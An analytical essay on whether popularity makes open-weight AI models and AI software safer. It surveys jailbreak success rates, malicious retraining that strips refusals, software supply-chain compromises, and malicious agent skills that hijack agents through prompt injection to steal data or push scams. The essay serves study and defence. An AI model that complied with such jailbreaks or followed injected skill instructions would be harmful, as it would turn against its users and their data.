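The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that this loss of control is permanent once the weights are public. In tests for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well defended hosted models.

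Suppose prompt injection works 5% of the time on an open-weight model, and the developer releases a new version on which it works 1% of the time. If operators upgrade 30% of the copies in use, the average success rate across all copies falls only to 3.8%. A hosted provider could upgrade every user at once, lowering the rate to 1%. Upgrades do even less against jailbreaks, because someone who wants forbidden help can keep using the old version.

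Developers can still learn from how their open-weight models are used. DeepSeek, for example, also sells access to its models on its own servers, so it can study attacks there and use what it learns in the next release. Outsiders, including attackers, can examine an open-weight model far more closely than they can examine ChatGPT, because they can inspect and alter its internal workings.

### Cisco's test of eight models

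Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells networking and security products. They sent each model 1,024 single messages designed to make it break its rules. They also ran automated attacks that each spread over a conversation. They used another language model to judge whether each attack had worked.

| Model | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
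|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

The average success rate was 13% for single messages and 64% for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, though their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

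The researchers think the differences between models come from the developers' priorities. Meta, for example, expects the companies that build on Llama to add their own protections. The developers' technical reports partly support this explanation. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to prevent malicious retraining, and conversational attacks on their models succeeded 52% of the time on average. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security, and the average for their models was 86%. But Llama did as badly as the models in the second group, so a developer's report is only a rough guide to how well its models resist these attacks.

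Gemma may have done well only because it is small. The version Cisco tested has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the other seven models, and may lose track of a long conversation before the attack can work. It did slightly worse than average on single messages. Testing a larger Gemma would help settle this. An independent repeat of the study would also be useful, because Cisco sells a product for protecting AI models, and Chang and colleagues recommend that companies buy this kind of protection.

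We can't properly compare these results with popularity, because Cisco gives only a combined figure of about 400 million downloads for leading open models by August 2025. The 2026 counts from TNW and Fortune cover whole families of models, and they allow a crude comparison for three developers:

| Developer | Downloads of all its models in 2026 | Success over a conversation for the model Cisco tested |
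|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 86% |
| Google | 418 million | 26% |
| Meta | 227 million | 87% |

The most and least downloaded families did equally badly. But this doesn't show whether popularity helps, because the downloads came after Cisco's attacks and include many models that Cisco didn't attack, and three developers are too few to show a pattern. Even with exact download counts for each model, we would have to separate the effect of popularity from the effects of model size and the developer's interest in safety.

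### Seven models and an apostrophe

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven smaller models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft. They gave each model the same 250 harmful prompts, some stated plainly and others disguised in various ways.

The study measured success in two ways. The language model Phi-4 classified each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Separately, a simple program counted every answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase.

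| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks worst of the seven according to the simple program, second best if partly harmful answers count, and best if only harmful ones do. Much of the disagreement arises because the program recognised refusals such as "I can't" only when they had a straight apostrophe, and Llama-3.1-8B often used a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 answers it counted as successes were such refusals. Without them, the model's score falls from 40.8% to 21.2%.

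Phi-4 is probably a better judge than the program, but it isn't reliable yet. It was one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers, and it was given only the first 500 characters of each answer. Niloy and Rahaman haven't checked its judgements against a proper set of human judgements, and a preliminary check by someone without expertise found much less harm than Phi-4 did.

Larger models tended to resist better, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. The p-value was 0.12, so Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size doesn't significantly predict resistance. But with seven models a correlation has to be about 0.79 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a real effect. A study of popularity with so few models would have the same problem, and a quirk in the judge could determine its result.

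### Removing a model's refusals

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models withstand this retraining.

They altered each model in nine ways, two of which imitated harmless customisation, and tried 40 settings for each. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied. They kept only the settings that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Otherwise, a ruined model that agrees to everything could look dangerous. Qwen3-8B's score on this test fell from 59% to 18% when they chose settings for harmfulness alone.

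All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective alteration. Among ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar or higher scores.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as some of the most popular open-weight models. That is generous, since five are experimental versions of a single Llama model that researchers had trained to resist attack. All 21 belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, so the study can't compare popular families with obscure ones. But if heavy use protected models against tampering, we would expect at least one of these families to show that protection, and none did.

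Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. With four of the defences, the average score after malicious alterations stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models that already followed instructions. A defence called TAR did a little better, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 in a version of Llama that TAR's inventors had released, but that version scored only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Another defence, Booster, worked well on one model against a deliberately weakened attack but failed against the full-strength one.

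### What outside study can improve

Outside researchers can at least stop developers from trusting defences that don't work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, notes that inventors of defences against tampering often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of malicious training. When other people have attacked these defences, the best has lasted only several hundred steps.

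A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals reveals less. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a joint study with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, in which researchers removed harmful material from the training data. The filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added after training, and the model lost little of its ability in other areas. Because the developer has to filter the data before training, the method can improve the next release but not copies already in circulation.

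AISI also recommends that, before a model's release, testers with full access alter it as an attacker would and measure the worst it can then do. If the altered model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private. After a release, the developer can stop offering the download and publish a safer replacement. This slows the spread of the old version and may make it obsolete sooner, especially if the replacement is also more capable.

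Wide use may make open-weight models a little more secure, since researchers tend to study popular models. But much of this research is public, so developers of obscure models can read it too. An open-weight developer with few users therefore has better access to useful findings than a small hosted-model developer whose larger rivals keep their bounty reports secret.

Companies that build products on open-weight models can add their own protections. Niloy and Rahaman tried four of these on two models, with 20 attacks on each. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, however the user framed them, reduced the number of successful attacks from 10 to 2 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Having the model reword each message before answering it also reduced the number to 1 on Llama, but on Mistral the number rose to 12.

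The samples are tiny, and Niloy and Rahaman counted successes using the program with the apostrophe problem, so the exact numbers don't mean much. They also didn't measure how often the standing instruction made the models refuse harmless requests. Still, a protection tested on one model may not work on another. This gives popular models a modest advantage, because a company that uses one is more likely to find protections already tested on it.

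### DeepSeek's rapid growth

DeepSeek's models should be a good test of whether adoption quickly makes open-weight models more secure. Their downloads rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and September 2025, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT models on a standard set of harmful requests. The results for the largest DeepSeek model in the study and for GPT-4 Turbo depended heavily on the attack:

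| Attack | DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 40.0% | 9.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| The most successful automated attack | 52.8% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was much better than the DeepSeek models at refusing harmful requests and resisting familiar jailbreaks, but the strongest automated attack removed its advantage. The comparison is also rather dated, since the GPT models came from 2023. The DeepSeek models were small, distilled ones, so the results reveal little about the main model that DeepSeek's customers were using.

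Within the DeepSeek family, one attack that uses access to the weights succeeded 33% of the time on the smallest model and 55% on the largest. Niloy and Rahaman, by contrast, found that larger models resisted better. Size therefore seems a poor guide to resistance, at least across different kinds of attack.

In 2025, CAISI tested more recent models, comparing three from DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

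CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The government has an interest in that conclusion, but Cisco's jailbreak tests had a similar result. Attacks over a conversation succeeded about twice as often against DeepSeek V3.1 as against GPT-OSS-20b. Both models are open-weight, so releasing the weights can't explain the difference.

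The order of DeepSeek's releases also fits poorly with the idea that wide use makes a model more secure. V3.1 came out about three months after R1-0528, yet CAISI found R1-0528 more secure. A few months may be too short for DeepSeek to apply what it learned from users to a new model, and it may have cared more about capability and price. Either way, security didn't improve steadily despite a very large increase in downloads.

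One comparison does favour the more popular model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, over DeepSeek R1. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many early downloads as R1, and OpenAI's models resist attack better than DeepSeek's. But OpenAI had years of experience defending ChatGPT before it released gpt-oss, so the people who downloaded the model probably contributed little to its resistance.

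### Open-weight releases of 2026

Tests of newer open-weight models have focused on capabilities. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 for capability and cost, and reported no jailbreak or hijacking results. AISI tested the hacking abilities of V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and found that safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. In tests by AISI and CAISI, the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 also didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

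These were exercises on test systems, and a model that helps with a security exercise wouldn't necessarily help a criminal. They also don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed. But DeepSeek's models handled more of OpenRouter's traffic in October than any other company's, and V4 Pro's refusals, at least on hacking, were still easy to get past.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 with a method that could also help to compare popular models with obscure ones. It took 31 public hijacking attacks, found which worked best on each model in a set of practice scenarios, and then measured how often that attack succeeded in new scenarios. This is fairer than using one attack on every model, because a single attack might suit some models better than others. But the method could still make obscure models look more secure than they are, as 0DIN's test might, if people developed most of the 31 attacks against popular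 models.

### Little-used models and altered copies

A rarely downloaded model with its own design has some protection against criminals who want many victims, as long as attacks on popular models don't also work on it. But it gets less outside testing, and its users have fewer ready-made filters. They may also wait longer for a better version if the developer is small. Having few users does not protect a model against misuse.

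Many little-used models are altered copies of popular ones, and altering a model can weaken it by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that even training on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests. One Llama model's average score for this was 0.35 after harmless customisation and 0.85 after malicious alterations. The 0.35 comes from the most harmful of the 40 settings they tried, so an ordinary company that customises a model would probably do less damage. Starting from a version with one of the published defences lowered the 0.35 to 0.26, so a defence that fails against a determined attacker may still protect against accidents.

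Qwen has more than 150,000 published derivatives. None of these studies tested a random sample of them, so we don't know how many are weaker than the original. Some may be stronger, since developers can use extra training to improve a model's resistance. But however many people have tested the original Qwen, their results don't automatically apply to its derivatives. A company that customises a popular model needs to test its own version, and someone who downloads a stranger's copy needs to find out whether anyone has tested that copy.

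## Which AI systems attackers have chosen in practice

Many real attacks on AI users have targeted the software around the model rather than the model itself. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that other people build on, so everyone who installs it also installs the attacker's code. If attackers choose targets by how many people they can reach, they should prefer components that many AI products share.

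### The Ultralytics releases

Ultralytics is an AI library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker published versions of it that downloaded a program for mining cryptocurrency onto users' machines. Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) puts the library's downloads at almost 60 million.

The attacker published four malicious versions through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python code, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The first stayed up for about 12 hours and the second for about 1 hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Two days later, the attacker used an old publishing token (a kind of password) that nobody had revoked to release two more, the first of which stayed up for about 8 hours.

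The 60 million downloads are a lifetime total for all versions. That total explains why the library was worth attacking, but it doesn't measure how many people got the miner. PyPI gives no download count for the four versions and doesn't identify who first noticed them.

The project was heavily used, but its automated build process still had a weakness that let the attacker in. Vumetric notes that somebody had already reported it. Afterwards PyPI removed the four versions and planned to flag old publishing tokens that a project no longer needs. It was also building a way to quarantine a suspicious package while a person investigates, which it used 15 months later.

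### The LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a package that lets a program send requests to models from many companies. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them.

The attackers got in through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM scanned its code with a tool called Trivy, and that a compromised copy of Trivy could read the passwords for publishing new releases. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as one step in a campaign that had already compromised Trivy and several other tools. Three days later, the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services.

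The malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its research product. An engineer there traced the crash to the malware with the help of Claude Code. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) claims that the company was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

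Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's account seems the most reliable, because PyPI runs the site and breaks the time down into 79 minutes until the first report and about 72 more until the quarantine. The longer period explains most of the gap in downloads, since the rates are similar, at about 1,000 a minute in Hnyk's count and about 780 in PyPI's.

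Neither number is a count of victims. One automated system can install the same package many times, and FutureSearch installed a malicious version without losing any user data. People who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were also safe, because it uses fixed versions of its components (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)). But PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. FutureSearch got its copy this way, through a plugin in a code editor.

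Dholakia and Jaff's team replaced its keys, paused releases and hired Mandiant, Google's security firm, to investigate. On 30 March it published a clean version from a new build system with separate environments, so that one compromised tool can do less damage.

PyPI recommends that users wait before installing new versions, for example three days. That wait would have kept out both LiteLLM versions and the three Ultralytics versions for which Snyk gives times. But it works only if somebody notices the malware in the meantime. With a popular package somebody probably will, because many people won't wait. If the few users of an obscure package all waited, the malware could still be undetected after three days unless a researcher happened to scan the package.

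The attackers may not have chosen LiteLLM for its popularity. They may have stolen whatever keys Trivy could reach and used the ones that worked. PyPI describes this kind of attack as a cycle, in which attackers use keys stolen through one package to get into the next. If that happened here, the LiteLLM attack is better evidence that shared components are dangerous than that attackers study market share. Still, a key to a package with millions of weekly installs is more useful to attackers than a key to one with few, so attackers with many stolen keys would presumably try the ones for popular packages first.

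### The packages that language models share

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, show how far an attack on a shared component could spread. They examined the code of 52 open-source language models and found 482 Python packages. Most of the packages (60.1%) appeared in only one project, but a few core packages, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch, appeared in more than three quarters of the projects.

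Of the projects that listed the packages they need, 75.8% listed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Of the 52 projects, 17.3% had accepted a code change that dealt with a vulnerability. Half the vulnerabilities in these packages had gone undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally.

These figures measure exposure, not attacks. A project can list a vulnerable package without using the faulty part, and the average project dates from 2021, so some of these projects are probably old research code that hardly anyone runs. The attackers who compromised Ultralytics and LiteLLM took over the way each project published its releases, so they didn't need a flaw in either package's own code. A package with no reported vulnerabilities, whether popular or obscure, can be compromised in the same way.

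### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. Users extend it with skills, which are written instructions for doing a task, sometimes with code attached. Anyone can share skills on a public registry called ClawHub. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the registry nearly doubled between March and June, from 33,399 skills to 65,175.

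Within weeks, attackers were uploading malicious skills to ClawHub. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on the site around the beginning of February and judged 341 of them malicious, 335 of which apparently came from a single campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that by 16 February the company had found 824 among more than 10,700. The main campaign tried to get users to install malware that steals passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency.

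The attackers could publish these skills with almost no effort. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), ClawHub required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. Another security team traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

The attackers seem to have considered the value of each victim as well as the number of victims. About a third of the malicious skills Koi found in its first check posed as cryptocurrency tools, whose users are more likely to have something a thief can steal and spend. Another 57 posed as tools for YouTube, which far more people use than cryptocurrency.

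OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill when it is published and every day after that. It now blocks any skill that VirusTotal flags as malicious. It also warned users that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction written in ordinary language may not look like malware.

That warning was justified. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that were still available. Another company had publicly identified one of them in March, and people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. A server from the original campaign was still in use more than three months after its exposure. (Unit 42 and Koi aren't fully independent witnesses. Palo Alto Networks now sells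 Koi's product, and both have an interest in making the problem look serious.)

The academics Xiong and Zhang give less biased evidence that the scanning is unreliable. Three scanners had all checked 61,990 skills, and they disagreed about 38% of them. Two people with experience in software security then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the two reviewers thought needed attention. These catch rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could verify exactly, so the rates for the whole registry could be quite different.

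Users don't make up for the scanners' shortcomings. The top tenth of skills in OpenClaw's registry got 47% of all downloads, and 78% of skills had no stars or comments. So although OpenClaw's popularity brought attackers to the whole registry, it does very little to get a typical skill examined.

### Seven registries compared

*MalSkills* (2026) allows a better test of whether attackers prefer the biggest targets, because it ran the same detection tool over seven registries instead of relying on whatever people had reported. The tool flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 of them were malicious. Dividing the confirmed skills by the size of each registry gives the last column:

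| Registry | Skills | Confirmed malicious | Malicious per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 230 | 61 |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 25 | 7 |
| Skills.sh | 30,789 | 7 | 2 |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 25 | 8 |
| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 35 | 32 |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 20 | 19 |
| Skills.rest | 9,643 | 58 | 60 |

ClawHub had by far the most malicious skills, which fits the target argument. But Skills.rest, a quarter of its size, had almost the same rate of malicious skills, and Skills.sh, nearly as large as ClawHub, had only 2 per 10,000. Excluding ClawHub, each of the three small registries had a higher rate than any of the three large ones.

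There are good reasons not to read much into that ordering. The number of skills in a registry doesn't measure how many people use it. Registries also differ in how they check new skills, and some list the same skills as others. A single attacker can also change the ordering. The account that published 677 skills could have made almost any of these registries look like the one attackers prefer. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, concludes that they reflect a few large campaigns.

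Estimates of the overall rate of malicious skills vary just as widely. Koi's first check found that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed only 157 out of 98,380, or 0.16%. Koi looked at one registry in the middle of a campaign. The second study counted a skill only if it misbehaved during a test and two reviewers agreed that it was malicious, so its figure is a minimum. OpenClaw's rate can be compared with another agent's only if both were measured the same way.

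### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Some malicious skills are a form of prompt injection, because the agent reads instructions that turn it against its user. In the 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed as malicious, 84% of the harmful features were in the written instructions and related documentation rather than in separate code. The researchers classed 16 of the skills as "agent hijackers", which mainly try to override the agent's normal instructions, and 110 as data thieves.

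Unit 42 describes two skills that used the agent itself to make money. One was presented as a financial adviser but made the agent recommend products through links that could earn its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet as part of a scheme to profit from a new token. Real people could install both skills, which makes them better evidence about attackers than CAISI's hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models, which used simulated victims.

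None of these studies of skills counts confirmed victims, so we still don't know how many people lost anything. Download counts are an especially poor substitute because the attackers on ClawHub inflated theirs to look trustworthy. The crashed computer at FutureSearch is stronger evidence of a real victim than thousands of such downloads, but that attack used ordinary malware without prompt injection.

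*MalSkillBench* finds that most of the malicious skills in its sample were familiar kinds of malware repackaged as skills. Koi identified the Mac malware in the main campaign as a product that criminals could already rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Because the malware already existed and publishing was free, switching to OpenClaw cost attackers almost nothing, which helps explain why they came so quickly.

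A skill also differs from an emailed injection because the user has to choose to install it, whereas anyone can send an email. The OpenClaw case therefore shows that criminals will try to turn a popular agent against its users, but not how often they succeed against an assistant whose users install nothing.

### Criminals' own choice of model

The attacks on LiteLLM and OpenClaw provide almost no evidence about which models criminals prefer when they want help with forbidden tasks. LiteLLM works with models from many companies, so the people who stole keys from its users didn't have to choose a model.

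Misuse reports from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't easily show whether people who misuse AI care about a model's popularity, because no provider sees what criminals do with open-weight models on their own computers.

Suppose 300 criminals use a popular hosted model and its provider catches 20% of them, while 700 run open-weight models and investigators identify 1% of those. The public record would contain 60 cases of misuse for the hosted model and 7 for the open-weight ones. Criminals would appear to choose the hosted model nearly nine times as often, although fewer than half as many actually use it. If the provider improved its monitoring and caught more of them, its model would appear even more popular with criminals.

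Seized computers or conversations on criminal forums would be better evidence, because they could show which model criminals used even if its developer never noticed. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of a model's popularity on attackers' choices from the effect of its capability.

### Look-alikes and attacks nobody notices

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages rather than popular ones. According to PyPI, attackers either give these packages names that resemble those of other packages or plan to persuade people to install them. Koi likewise found 29 skills with names such as "clawhubb", which catch people who mistype the name of ClawHub's own tool.

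An imitation of this kind is both obscure and dangerous. The attacker imitates a popular name because many people will look for it, but the popular package stays intact and only those who install the imitation by mistake are harmed. Counting malicious packages would make obscure software look more dangerous, but counting downloads in the worst incidents might make it look safer. Users can reduce this risk by checking that they have the genuine package, which is easier when it is well known.

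An attack on a genuine, little-used package that its owner had stopped maintaining would be a different kind of counterexample. None of the incidents described here clearly fits, perhaps because attackers seldom target such packages or because such attacks go unnoticed.

LiteLLM gives a rough idea of how much popularity helps people notice malware. Based on PyPI's average download rate, people had downloaded the malicious versions about 62,000 times before anyone reported them. A package with 100 downloads a day would take about 20 months to reach that number. Automated scanning would probably catch the malware sooner, and a crash like FutureSearch's could reveal it on the first day, but users of an obscure package can't count on one another to report it.

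The record supports one part of the target argument fairly well. Attackers go where they can reach many people with little effort, as the speed of the campaign on ClawHub shows, and one successful attack on a shared component can spread very far. There is much less evidence that each user of a popular system is in greater danger, because hardly any of these sources compare the number of attacks with the number of users.

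Malicious versions of LiteLLM were downloaded 119,000 times, which was only about 0.16% of a month's installs because PyPI quarantined them so quickly. Suppose attackers took over an obscure package with 100 downloads a day and nobody noticed for a month. All 3,000 downloads that month would be malicious. The obscure package would be safer to install only if attackers were more than 600 times less likely to take it over than LiteLLM. They may well be, since PyPI hosts hundreds of thousands of packages, but finding out would require examining a random sample of the obscure ones.
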